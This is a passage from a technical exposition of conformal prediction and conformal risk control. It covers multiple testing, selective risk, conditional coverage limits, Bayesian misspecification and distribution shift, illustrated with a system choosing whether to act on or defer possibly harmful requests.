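Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid the problem by treating the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests:

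1. List the candidate settings in advance.
2. For each setting, take the hypothesis that its true risk is above alpha, and compute a p-value from the calibration data. A small p-value means that so few errors would be unlikely if the hypothesis were true.
3. Apply a multiple-testing procedure that limits the probability of even one false rejection to delta. Rejecting a hypothesis certifies that setting.
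4. Pick any certified setting, such as the one that acts most often.

The simplest procedure, the Bonferroni correction, divides delta by the number of settings. With 100 settings and 199 cases, a setting could then make only one error, instead of five, and still be certified as meeting the 5 percent cap on errors per case. Fixed sequence testing is less conservative because it tests each setting at the full delta. The operator orders the settings before looking at the calibration data, usually with the most cautious first, and stops testing at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad setting only if it certifies the first bad one in the sequence, which has a probability of at most delta.

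This argument doesn't require risk to fall as caution rises. If risk goes up and down along the sequence, testing may stop before it reaches some good settings, but the probability of certifying a bad one is still at most delta. The method assumes that cases are independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

To control selective risk, the test counts only the calibration cases on which the system would act. With 80 such cases, a 5 percent cap at a delta of 10 percent allows one harmful action. A 1.6 percent cap requires at least 145 actions, none of them harmful. A system that acts on 40 percent of requests needs about 360 labelled cases to reach that number, compared with 158 for the guarantee that holds only on average.

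### Recent results on losses that can rise with caution

Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that using the conformal risk control formula on such a loss without any correction can bring the expected loss arbitrarily close to B, whatever alpha is. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) works through the example behind this result. A system has many settings with the same true risk, which is above alpha, and with errors that are independent across settings. It also has one fully cautious setting that never causes a loss. The formula selects the first setting that happens to have few enough calibration errors.

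With 199 cases, an alpha of 5 percent and a true risk of 10 percent, each bad setting has about a 0.4 percent chance of passing by luck. The expected loss is 3.1 percent with 100 bad settings, which is within the 5 percent cap, but it rises to 9.8 percent with 1,000 because at least one of them nearly always passes.

Aldirawi and colleagues prove that, for m settings and n independent calibration cases, the expected loss exceeds alpha by at most an amount of order √(log m / n), provided that the most cautious setting has a true risk of at most alpha. For 100 settings and losses between 0 and 1, their bound on the excess is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 calibration cases, 1.8 points with 10,000 and 0.56 points with 100,000. An operator can subtract this bound from alpha beforehand, but with 1,000 cases it is larger than a 5 percent target. They also show that the excess under this formula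 is of that order in the worst case, though a different selection rule might do better.

Real losses are often much better behaved than the worst case. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) bases its correction on stability, meaning how little the loss on a case changes when that case is left out of the data used to choose the threshold. If leaving cases out raises the average loss by at most β, aiming for alpha − β keeps the expected loss within alpha. For losses that never rise as caution increases, β is zero and the original theorem follows.

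Angelopoulos applies this to selective risk by giving a wrong answer a loss of 1, a right answer a loss of 0 and an abstention a loss of alpha. The average loss is at most alpha exactly when the error rate among answers is at most alpha. In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, he used 1,000 calibration images and aimed for 90 percent accuracy among answered cases. The estimated β was 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90 percent without the correction and slightly above with it. Learn then Test, at a delta of 10 percent, was far more conservative, as expected from its stronger guarantee. However, he estimated β by resampling the calibration data, and he leaves a proof that such estimates are reliable to future work.

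### Filtering cases before controlling the risk

An operator might instead filter out doubtful requests first and run conformal risk control on the rest. Xu, Guo and Wei (2025) point out in *Selective Conformal Risk Control* that this can break exchangeability. If the operator sets the filter using only the calibration cases, a new case that passes is not exchangeable with the calibration cases that pass, because the new case had no influence on the filter.

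Xu and colleagues solve this by including the new case when they set the filter, which they can do because the filter uses a case's features and not its outcome. The cases that pass are then exchangeable, and the usual proof applies. The operator needs at least about 1/alpha − 1 calibration cases that pass, which is 19 for a 5 percent cap and 63 for a 1.6 percent cap. Xu and colleagues also offer a version that needs less computation because it doesn't recompute the filter for every new case, and its guarantee holds with high probability.

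Bai and Jin control selective risk for a batch of N new requests. Their method uses the calibration data to compute a non-negative number E for each request, such that the expected product of E and the loss is at most 1. A large E is therefore evidence that the loss is small. The system finds the largest r for which r requests each have an E of at least N/(alpha × r), and acts on those r requests.

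The proof uses the fact that alpha × r × E/N is at least 1 for each request the system acts on. Such a request adds its loss divided by r to the average loss, and that amount is at most alpha × loss × E/N. The expected value of this bound is at most alpha/N, so summing over all N requests, the expected average loss is at most alpha. The construction of E requires only exchangeability. A batch in which the system never acts counts as having zero risk.

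A system that never acts satisfies any cap on selective risk, so an operator also needs to know how often the system will act. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives a limit that applies to every method. If a fraction μ of requests is harmful and at most a fraction α of actions may be harmful, the system must withhold action on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of requests. With 20 percent of requests harmful and a 1.6 percent cap, that is about 19 percent. If a system has to withhold action on 60 percent to meet the same cap, its harm score may be ranking requests poorly, or it may have too few calibration cases. More data would help only if it has too few cases.

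*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) combines three bounds in a single certificate. They are an upper bound on selective risk, a lower bound on the share of cases the system acts on, and a lower bound on average utility, which includes a penalty for each abstention. If no threshold satisfies the user's limits, the procedure reports that the task is infeasible. On one image data set, the share of cases it certified for action was 22 percentage points higher than with a Hoeffding-based method, but the Hoeffding-based method did better on another.

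### Who chooses alpha?

In all these methods, the user picks alpha, and delta where there is one, before calibration. The theorems hold for any values and give no reason to prefer one over another. An operator who has the utility table and trustworthy probabilities doesn't need an alpha, because the table already gives the 1.6 percent threshold. The risk per case and the selective risk then depend on which requests arrive.

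An operator who chooses an alpha implicitly assigns a loss to harm. If a 5 percent cap per case leads the system to act on requests with up to a 20 percent chance of harm, then acting at 20 percent breaks even with deferring only if the loss from a harmful action is 0.3/0.2, or 1.5 units. The table sets that loss at 19. An operator who thinks 1.5 is too low should choose a smaller alpha.

The alpha that matches a given set of losses also varies between streams of requests. Suppose 40 percent of requests have a 1 percent chance of being harmful and the rest have a 30 percent chance. The best policy is to act on the safer group and defer the others, and a selective-risk cap of 1 percent produces this policy. If the chance of harm in the safer group falls to 0.2 percent, the best policy stays the same, but a system that acts as often as the cap allows would also carry out some of the riskier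 requests, about 1.1 percent of the whole stream. It would lose 5.4 units on each of these compared with deferring. The least cautious threshold that meets a cap uses all the risk the cap allows, even when deferring the extra requests would be better.

One response is to assign larger losses to worse outcomes. Bates and colleagues illustrate this with a system for reading brain scans, in which missing a stroke has a loss of 100 and leaving out the label "normal" has a loss of 0.1. In the running example, a harmful action would have a loss of 19 and any deferral a loss of 0.3. The total loss can then rise as the system becomes more cautious, so the operator would need a method that allows for this. Even then, the method would guarantee only that the expected loss stays below a chosen level, not that it is as low as possible.

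Bai and Jin come closer to optimising by letting the user specify a reward for acting. They show that, in large samples, the system earns the most reward within a cap on risk per case if it ranks cases by expected loss divided by expected reward. To compute that ratio for a request, the system must estimate the probability that the request is harmful, much as a Bayesian agent does. If the estimate is poor, the cap still holds, but the system earns less reward.

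A cap on the rate of harmful actions is easier to justify when the people affected can't agree on how bad each outcome would be, or when a regulator sets the limit for an operator whose probabilities it has no reason to trust. An auditor needs only labelled records to compare the rate with the cap, not anyone's prior or utilities.

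## Does 95 percent coverage mean a 95 percent chance in the case at hand?

Coverage of 95 percent does not mean a 95 percent chance in the case at hand. A rule that ignores the request and returns both labels 95 percent of the time and an empty set otherwise has exactly 95 percent coverage. But neither set gives any information about the request, and anyone who sees which set was returned knows whether it contains the correct label. The rule even has 95 percent coverage for each kind of request taken separately, because a random number alone determines which set it returns.

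Nobody would use this rule on purpose, but more sensible methods can fail in the same way.

### An interval that the data rule out

*Confidence Intervals vs Bayesian Intervals* (Jaynes, 1976) gives a well-known example about confidence intervals. A 90 percent confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures an unknown constant 90 percent of the time, whatever the constant is. In the example, which the blog post *How long will my machine last?* (2023) reprints, a chemical prevents a device from failing for the first θ hours. After that, the remaining time to failure is exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour. Three devices fail after 12, 14 and 16 hours, so θ can't be more than 12.

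On average, a device fails one hour after θ, so the mean failure time minus one hour, which is 13 here, is an unbiased estimate of θ. The shortest 90 percent confidence interval based on this estimate runs from 0.83 below it to 0.85 above it, or from 12.17 to 13.85 hours, but the data rule out every value in that interval. (Jaynes printed 12.15 to 13.83, which swaps the two margins, but this hardly affects the coverage.)

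The method is still valid because 90 percent of its intervals over repeated samples contain θ. In about 2.7 percent of samples, the interval lies entirely above the earliest failure time, and the user can see this from the data.

With a flat prior, the posterior rises up to 12 hours and is zero beyond it. The shortest range with 90 percent of the probability is 11.23 to 12 hours. This range is also a valid 90 percent confidence interval, because the earliest of three failures comes within 0.77 hours of θ in 90 percent of samples. The two methods have the same coverage, so coverage can't explain why one is better. The Bayesian method is better because it uses the earliest failure time, which contains all the information in the data about θ, while the other method uses only the mean.

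### Recognisable subsets

R. A. Fisher thought a probability was meaningful only if nobody could pick out a subset of cases with a different frequency. Statisticians call such a subset recognisable or relevant. In 1959 Robert Buehler defined the idea precisely in terms of bets. A feature of the data is relevant if, whatever the true value is, the interval's coverage among cases with that feature differs from the stated rate in the same direction and by at least some fixed amount.

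Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, give an example in which coverage differs from the chance of being right in the case at hand. Two independent draws are each equally likely to be θ − 1, θ or θ + 1, where θ is an unknown whole number. The interval from the smaller draw to the larger misses θ only if both draws are θ − 1 or both are θ + 1, so its coverage is 7/9, or 78 percent. But if the draws are 3 and 5, θ must be 4 and the interval is certain to contain it. If both draws are 3, the interval is the single number 3, and it is right only one time in three.

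If someone pays 7/9 for a ticket that pays 1 if the interval is right, and does so every time the two draws agree, they will lose 4/9 per ticket on average. De Finetti's betting argument doesn't rule out this price. Someone who prices "right" at 7/9 and "wrong" at 2/9 is coherent, so an opponent can't guarantee a profit from a single pair of draws. Pawitan and colleagues therefore add a market of well-informed bettors, where an opponent could buy the ticket at 1/3 and sell it to this person at 7/9 for a certain profit.

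There is a theorem that, under certain regularity conditions, if the confidence in an interval comes from the full likelihood, no relevant subsets remain, meaning no identifiable subsets of the possible data on which the coverage rate is consistently higher or lower than stated. The coverage rate can then sometimes serve as a degree of confidence in the observed interval, as it does for the mean of normal data with a known variance. Conformal prediction doesn't use a likelihood, so the theorem doesn't justify treating its coverage rate as a degree of confidence in a particular prediction set.

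The size of a prediction set is often relevant to the chance that it is right in the case at hand. Suppose a method with 95 percent coverage returns both labels for 60 percent of requests and "harmless" alone for the other 40 percent. It can't be wrong when it returns both labels, so all its errors are among the requests labelled "harmless" alone, and its coverage on those requests is only 87.5 percent. If the system acts on exactly those requests, its selective risk is 12.5 percent.

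### Coverage given what?

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) distinguishes guarantees by what they hold fixed: the data used to build the predictor, the features of the new case, its true label, or a combination of these. An operator might also want a guarantee for a particular group of cases, or for the cases the system selects for action.

| Held fixed | What the rate describes | What split conformal prediction offers |
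|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole procedure, including calibration | At least 1 − alpha |
| Calibration data | Future requests under the present threshold | A rate that varies around the target in a known way |
| True label | Harmful requests only, for example | At least 1 − alpha, with a separate threshold for each label |
| Group | Requests from new accounts, for example | At least 1 − alpha, with a separate threshold for each group |
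| Selection | Requests that the system acts on | No guarantee without the methods for selective risk |
| Exact features | Requests identical to this one | No useful guarantee if identical requests never recur |

### Coverage for one calibration set

Section 1's figures for the coverage of a computed interval came from a Beta distribution, which can be derived in a few steps. Suppose the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and let F(s) be the probability that a score is at most s. If the threshold is s, the coverage on future cases is F(s). Applying F to the n calibration scores gives n independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. The threshold is the kth smallest score, so its coverage is the kth smallest of these uniform draws.

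That value is at most c exactly when at least k of the n draws are at most c, which has a binomial probability. Differentiating this probability with respect to c gives the density

n! / ((k − 1)! (n − k)!) × cᵏ⁻¹ (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

which is the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1), the marginal coverage. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes, the marginal guarantee controls only this mean, while the lower tail determines how often an operator gets an unfavourable calibration set.

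With 99 calibration cases and an alpha of 5 percent, k is 95 and coverage follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution across calibration sets. The mean is 95 percent and the standard deviation is √(0.95 × 0.05/101), or about 2.2 percentage points. Coverage is below 95 percent for about 44 percent of calibration sets. It is below 90 percent if at least 95 of the 99 uniform draws are below 0.9, which has a 2.5 percent chance. With 999 calibration cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

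An operator who wants at least 90 percent coverage from one calibration set of 99 cases can use this calculation in reverse: aiming for 95 percent gives a 97.5 percent chance of getting it. Vovk proved this kind of guarantee for split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Bian and Barber (2023) with showing that no such guarantee is possible for full conformal prediction in general, even though it has the same marginal coverage.

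More calibration data therefore solves the problem of an unlucky threshold. It doesn't make coverage equal across different kinds of case.

### Coverage for each label

Vovk tested this on 4,601 emails, using 999 for calibration, 1,000 for testing and the rest for training. He set the target error rate at 5 percent and averaged the results over eight random splits. The prediction sets missed the true label for 3.64 percent of legitimate emails and 9.06 percent of spam. They missed it for 6.70 percent of messages with few dollar signs and 2.86 percent of messages with many.

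He then gave each label its own threshold. To decide whether "spam" belongs in a set, he compared the new message's score only with those of past spam, and he did the same for "legitimate". Past spam and the next spam message are exchangeable, as are past legitimate emails and the next one, so the usual proof applies within each label. The error rates became 5.10 percent for legitimate email and 5.15 percent for spam.

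This is useful when one kind of error is much worse than the other, as in the running example. An operator can ensure that, on average, at most 5 percent of harmful requests get a set without the label "harmful". But the chance that a request is harmful, given its set, still depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose the method returns "harmless" alone for 5 percent of harmful requests and 40 percent of harmless ones:

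| Share of all requests that are harmful | Chance of harm when the set is "harmless" alone |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.25% |
| 20% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 11.1% |

The coverage for each label is the same in every row. Acting is better than deferring only below 1.6 percent, so the same prediction set justifies acting in the first row but not in the other two.

### Why nobody can guarantee coverage for every case

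A guarantee of 95 percent coverage for each combination of features would come closest to a statement about the case at hand. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain why people want it. A doctor whose predictions have 95 percent marginal coverage could be wrong about every patient under 25, as long as the predictions for older patients were right often enough to bring the overall rate to 95 percent.

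Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution, building on a lemma by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, who wrote *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). Suppose a method has at least 1 − alpha coverage at almost every feature value, for every possible distribution of the data. Then at almost every feature value that has zero probability on its own:

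- If the outcome is a label, the set includes each possible label with a probability of at least 1 − alpha, even labels that are never correct there.
- If the outcome is a number, the set has infinite length with a probability of at least 1 − alpha.

With two labels and an alpha of 5 percent, sets must contain at least 1.9 labels on average. The rule at the start of this section ignores the request and has exactly this average, so no method with the guarantee can produce smaller sets on average than that rule does.

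The proof compares two worlds that can't be distinguished using the data. Suppose that, for some range of feature values, a method leaves "harmful" out of its sets more than 5 percent of the time. Because no single feature value has a positive probability, some part of that range is so small that the past data will almost certainly contain no cases from it. A second world could be identical except that every request in this small region is harmful. The past data will almost always look the same in both worlds, so in the second world the method still leaves out "harmful" more than 5 percent of the time in this region, and it is wrong whenever it does. The guarantee must hold in every world, so the method can't have it.

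The theorem doesn't apply when an exact combination of features recurs, because an operator can then calibrate on past cases with that combination alone. Free-text requests technically fall under this exception, but almost none appears twice, so it rarely helps with them. The theorem also covers only guarantees from a finite amount of data. A method may have good coverage everywhere, and under smoothness assumptions its coverage can approach the target at each feature value as the data grow, but good coverage everywhere can't be proved for every distribution.

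Barber and colleagues weakened the requirement to 95 percent coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least 10 percent of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5 percent marginal coverage. Even if all the errors fell in one subgroup containing 10 percent of the population, its error rate would be 0.5/10, or 5 percent. The resulting sets are usually very wide, but Barber and colleagues proved that when no feature value has a positive probability, no method can make the average set essentially shorter.

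The reason is that "every subgroup" can include any collection of people. If no two people have the same features, a list of feature values can pick out even the tenth of the population with the most surprising outcomes. The prediction sets would have to cover 95 percent of those outcomes too.

### Coverage for chosen groups

The operator can get useful guarantees by naming the groups in advance. If the groups don't overlap, the simplest method is to calibrate each one separately. At an alpha of 5 percent, each group needs at least 19 calibration cases for a finite threshold, and Vovk suggests keeping each group above about 100.

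Real groups do overlap. A request can come from a new account and also mention chemicals. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle this by letting the threshold vary with the features. It is a sum of adjustments, one for each group that the case belongs to. The method works as follows:

1. For a new case, take a candidate outcome and compute its score.
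2. Add this score to the calibration scores and fit the adjustments to all n + 1 of them. The fit charges 1 − alpha for each unit by which a score is above its threshold and alpha for each unit by which it is below.
3. Include the candidate in the prediction set if its score is at or below the fitted threshold for the new case.
4. Repeat for every candidate. (The paper gives a shortcut that avoids refitting each time.)

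At the best fit, no small change to one group's adjustment can lower the total penalty. Raising the adjustment lowers the penalty at a rate of 1 − alpha for each of the group's scores above the threshold and raises it at a rate of alpha for each one below, so these effects cancel when a fraction alpha of the group's scores are above. The fit treats the new case like the calibration cases, so the new case's score is above its threshold with probability alpha. Scores exactly at the threshold complicate this argument slightly, but they can only raise coverage.

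Coverage in each group is therefore at least 1 − alpha. For continuous scores, it exceeds 1 − alpha by at most the number of groups divided by the product of n + 1 and the group's share of the population, where n is the number of calibration cases. With 10 groups, 9,999 calibration cases and an alpha of 5 percent, coverage in a group that makes up 20 percent of the population is between 95 and 95.5 percent.

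Gibbs and colleagues compared their method with ordinary quantile regression, which fits the same kind of threshold but leaves out the new case. They ran both on 100 simulated calibration sets, with a target of 90 percent coverage. When the number of adjustments was 5 or 10 percent of the number of calibration cases, ordinary quantile regression fell noticeably short of the target, while their method stayed close to it. But their guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, while the existing theory for quantile regression bounds the error for a single set, though much more loosely.

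Even 95 percent coverage within each group doesn't mean a 95 percent chance of being right in a particular case. Suppose new accounts and requests that mention chemicals each make up 20 percent of the stream, and 1 percent of requests are in both groups. The prediction sets could be wrong for every request in the overlap and still have 95 percent coverage in each group. The operator could add the overlap as a third group, but each further combination has fewer cases to calibrate on.

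### Does a credence avoid the problem?

A Bayesian would say that coverage rates mislead because they condition on too little, whereas a credence conditions on everything the agent knows. If an agent notices something that changes the odds, it updates, so by its own judgement there is no recognisable subset of cases left where the odds differ from its credence. In Jaynes's example, the posterior automatically gives no probability to values above 12 hours.

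Frequentists reply that a credence achieves this only by assumption. The impossibility proof doesn't depend on how a method computes its sets, so it applies to Bayesian sets too. A Bayesian model can give a probability of harm in a region with no data because its prior links that region to others, for example by treating similar requests as having similar risks. The prior, not the data, makes the second world in the proof very improbable. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for estimating the mean outcome at given features. When the outcome is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, that mean is the probability of harm, which is what the system needs.

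Suppose the system has seen 20 requests of a certain kind and none was harmful. One agent starts with a Beta(1, 49) prior for the rate of harm, which has a mean of 2 percent. After the 20 requests, its credence that the next one is harmful is 1/70, or 1.4 percent. Another agent starts with a uniform prior and ends with 1/22, or 4.5 percent. The first agent acts and the second defers. Both have conditioned on everything they know, including the same data, so the whole difference comes from their priors. After 2,000 such requests with no harm, both credences would be about 0.05 percent.

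Frequentists can make assumptions too. Vovk mentions that useful prediction sets with coverage at every feature value exist for a linear model with normal errors. The disagreement is therefore more about whether to assume something that links this case to others than about Bayesian methods. A system that must weigh harm against benefit on a single request can't avoid making such an assumption.

### Misreadings in medicine

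In practice, it is easy to confuse the coverage rate over many cases with the probability that a particular case is covered. Jessica Hullman lists four mistakes she has seen in papers on medical uses of conformal prediction in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*.

A conformal prediction set that uses a patient's features need not have 95 percent coverage for patients with those features, so it is a mistake to read the 95 percent as a measure of uncertainty for the individual. Her example of this mistake is a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, which notes that every patient is unique and recommends conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". The mistake is understandable, because the sets do differ from patient to patient. One reader of her post similarly noted that knowing a threshold catches most cases of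 a disease across a population isn't enough for a particular patient to decide whether a biopsy is worth having.

The nonconformity score only compares a candidate label with the model's prediction, so it doesn't reliably detect unfamiliar patients, even though some papers describe it as a measure of how strange a new case is. A model that is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar patient can still produce a small prediction set.

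Extensions of conformal prediction can handle some changes in the population, but the user has to specify which ones. In the work of Gibbs and colleagues, the user chooses the class of changes in advance.

Some versions of conformal prediction calibrate by label or by group, so the method isn't limited to marginal coverage. Sceptical papers overlook these versions when they reject the whole approach because plain split conformal prediction can fail for subgroups.

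Anastasios Angelopoulos, who co-wrote much of the work on risk control, had tried to prevent the first of these in 2021, in the comments on Hullman's earlier post *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?* He wrote that "the surgeon general's warning should be bigger" and put "on average" in capitals, adding that the method can make all its errors on one class.

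## What happens to each statement when its assumptions fail?

Someone who reads a 95 percent figure correctly can still be misled if the prior, the likelihood or the exchangeability assumption behind it is wrong.

### How a posterior becomes confident and wrong

A Bayesian model is misspecified when none of its hypotheses matches the process that generates the data. Bayes' rule still produces a posterior, because it only compares those hypotheses with one another.

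Suppose a system assumes that the rate of harm for some kind of request is either 1 percent or 10 percent, and gives each a probability of one half. The true rate is 3 percent, and 15 of the first 500 requests turn out harmful. Each harmful request is ten times as probable under the 10 percent rate, and each harmless one is 1.1 times as probable under the 1 percent rate, so the odds in favour of 1 percent are 1.1⁴⁸⁵/10¹⁵, or about 119,000 to 1. The system then acts on a credence of 1 percent that a request is harmful, although it would do 0.27 units better per request by deferring.

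The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far each hypothesis is from the truth. It is the average, over the true distribution of outcomes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the hypothesised one. It is 0.013 for the 1 percent rate and 0.037 for the 10 percent rate. On average, each new request shifts the log odds toward the 1 percent rate by the difference between these values, so the posterior concentrates exponentially fast on the 1 percent rate, even though that rate is also wrong.

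The closest hypothesis can also be good enough for one decision and bad for another. Suppose the errors of a numerical forecast follow a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which produces many more extreme values than a normal distribution. A model that assumes normal errors will converge to the normal distribution with the same mean and variance, because that is the closest.

| Event | Probability under the normal model | True probability |
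|---|---|---|
| Error within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean | 90% | 93.5% |
| Error more than 2.15 standard deviations above it | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Error more than 3.09 standard deviations above it | 0.1% | 0.64% |

If an action does harm only when the error exceeds some limit, this model works well at the stakes in the utility table, where acting and deferring break even at a 1.6 percent chance of harm. But if a harmful action lost 300 units instead of 19, the break-even chance would be 0.1 percent. A system that acted when its credence in harm was 0.1 percent would lose 1.9 units on average, compared with 0.3 for deferring. A conformal limit with a 0.1 percent error rate requires no assumption about the tail, but it needs at least 999 past errors.

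### Experiments with wrong models

The posterior doesn't always settle on the closest hypothesis within a reasonable time. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) simulated data in which only four predictors mattered, and let the Bayesian model choose from up to 50 or 100. The model assumed equally large noise in every case, but half the cases had no noise, with every predictor and the outcome at exactly zero, and the noise in the other half was correspondingly larger.

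The model included the true relationship between predictors and outcome, and the noiseless points lay exactly on it. Even so, the posterior gave most weight to models with many irrelevant predictors. Its predictions were poor, and their errors were larger than it implied. It recovered with enough data, but needed more with 100 predictors than with 50. When the noise was equal across points, standard Bayesian inference performed very well.

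Grünwald and van Ommen attribute the failure to averaging over models. A mixture of many complex models can give the observed data a higher probability than any single model does, and Bayes' rule then gives the mixture more weight even when it predicts the outcome less accurately. They call their setup "evilly chosen" and don't settle how often real data behave this way.

In *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, Fong and Holmes (2021) predicted the progression of diabetes in 442 patients, aiming for 80 percent coverage over 50 random splits of the data. With a reasonable prior, the Bayesian intervals covered 80.6 percent of outcomes. With a bad prior, which strongly favoured very small noise, they covered only 56.3 percent. Conformal intervals with scores computed from that same posterior covered 80.9 percent, but were about 1.6 times as long. In *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic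 Threshold Selection*, Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with their own splits. Bayesian coverage fell to 49.2 percent under the bad prior, while the conformal methods stayed between 79 and 81 percent.

Coverage can be correct overall but far too low in some groups and too high in others. Fong and Holmes simulated five groups with different noise levels and fitted a model that assumed the same level in all of them. Bayesian coverage was 83 percent overall, but 52.2 percent in the noisiest group and 100 percent in the quietest. Calibrating within each group brought coverage to between 78 and 84 percent in all five, by doubling the length of the intervals in the noisiest group and cutting it by about two thirds in the quietest.

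Both teams also report that Bayesian sets covered about 99 percent of diagnoses on a breast cancer data set when the target was 80 percent. Correct credences can produce this result, because a Bayesian set must contain at least one label. If one diagnosis has a probability of 99 percent, the smallest set with at least 80 percent probability covers 99 percent. Wu and colleagues nevertheless take the result as evidence that the Bayesian sets are unreliable. The conformal sets in Fong and Holmes's experiment covered only 81 percent because they were empty for at least 19 percent of patients, and an empty set gives a doctor no diagnosis to consider.

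### Repairing a Bayesian model

One remedy is to give the data less influence. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior. Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference, and setting η = 0 leaves the prior unchanged whatever the data. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with SafeBayes. For each candidate η, SafeBayes predicts each case using a hypothesis drawn at random from the tempered posterior given the earlier cases, then keeps the η with the lowest expected total log loss. In their experiments, SafeBayes did almost as well as standard inference when the model was right and far better when it was wrong.

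Tempering can't add a missing hypothesis. With η = 0.4, the odds in the example of two harm rates fall from 119,000 to 1 to about 107 to 1. The credence in harm rises only to 1.1 percent, so the system still acts.

Expanding the model does solve the problem in that example. If the model includes every possible rate of harm, with the Beta(1, 49) prior used earlier, 15 harmful requests out of 500 give a credence of 16/550, or 2.9 percent, and the system defers. In the forecasting example, the operator could replace the normal distribution with a t-distribution with unknown degrees of freedom.

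The operator can check whether a model needs expanding by calculating how probable the observed data would be if the fitted model were true. At a harm rate of 1 percent, about one in 5,000 samples of 500 requests would contain 15 or more harmful ones. Such a count shows that something is wrong with the model, but not what should replace it.

A more cautious approach is to keep a set of priors and act only if acting is the better choice under all of them. In the earlier example of 20 harmless requests, acting was better under one prior and deferring was better under the other, so a system that kept both would defer. Keeping several priors doesn't help if they are all paired with the same wrong likelihood.

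### How much coverage can a conformal method lose?

If the cases are not exchangeable, the coverage guarantee no longer holds as stated, but the loss may be small. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give a bound on it. They measure change by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For each calibration case i, let dᵢ be the distance between the distribution of the whole sequence of cases and its distribution after case i and the new case swap places. Each calibration case also has a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. The coverage is then at least

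1 − alpha − (w₁d₁ + ... + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + ... + wₙ).

The threshold is now weighted. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) describes it as the smallest score such that the calibration cases at or below it carry at least 1 − alpha of the total weight, which includes a weight of 1 for the new case. If every calibration case also has a weight of 1, this is ordinary conformal prediction.

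Suppose an operator has 1,000 independent calibration cases and a target of 90 percent. The recent 500 have the same distribution as the new case. The older 500 predate a change in the requests, and their distribution is at a total variation distance of 0.1 from the current one. For independent cases, Barber and colleagues show that dᵢ is at most twice the distance minus its square, which is 0.19 for the older cases. With equal weights, the loss of coverage is at most 500 × 0.19/1,001, or 9.5 percentage points, so coverage is at least 80.5 percent. Lowering the weight of the older cases from 1 to 0.1 reduces the maximum loss to 9.5/551, or 1.7 points.

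The bound is conservative. With equal weights and many cases, the loss in this example can't be much more than 5 points, because only half the cases come from the old distribution. The bound also holds when distances are measured between the scores instead of the cases, so a change in the requests that doesn't affect the scores causes no loss.

Barber and colleagues tested recency weights on records of electricity use in Australia. Coverage under ordinary conformal prediction fell far below the 90 percent target for a long stretch, while coverage under the weighted version stayed close to it. If the cases are exchangeable, the weighted version still has its full guarantee. The bound justifies giving recent cases more weight, but the operator usually can't use it to certify a coverage rate because the distances in the formula are unknown.

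### Reweighting when only the mix of cases changes

An operator who knows the form of the change may be able to correct for it. Under covariate shift, for example, the mix of features changes, but the probability of each outcome given the features stays the same. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed that conformal prediction keeps its guarantee under this shift if the operator weights each case by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of its features in the new stream divided by their probability in the old one.

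Suppose 20 percent of calibration requests mention chemicals, but 50 percent of requests in the new stream do. Each calibration request that mentions chemicals gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the sets used to miss the truth for 10 percent of requests that mention chemicals and 3.75 percent of the others, the overall error rate was 5 percent. Without reweighting, it would rise to 6.9 percent in the new stream.

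Reweighting reduces the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here, the 200 calibration requests have an effective sample size of 128. If a kind of request never appeared in the calibration data, reweighting cannot correct for its absence.

The operator also has to know the likelihood ratio. For free text, this usually means training a classifier to tell old requests from new ones and converting its probabilities into ratios. The guarantee assumes that the ratios are right, and Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, examine what happens when they are only estimates. Their method computes a posterior distribution for the risk at each threshold, using the estimated weights, and picks the least cautious threshold that keeps the risk below alpha with a posterior probability of, say, 95 percent. (The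 construction extends Snell and Griffiths's work on unweighted data.)

In three experiments, Lou and Luo set alpha at 10 percent and aimed for at most 5 percent of trials to exceed it. The first used simulated data. In the second, a model estimated wealth from satellite images of countries that were not in the calibration data. In the third, the test photographs of clothing were harder to classify than the calibration photographs. The figures give the share of trials in which the true risk was above 10 percent:

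| Method | Simulated data | Satellite images | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bates and colleagues' upper confidence bound, unweighted | 85.2% | 26.4% | 100% |
| Snell and Griffiths's posterior, unweighted | 92.3% | 29.0% | 100% |
| Weighted conformal risk control | 42.8% | 18.7% | 45.0% |
| Lou and Luo's weighted posterior | 5.0% | 1.6% | 6.5% |

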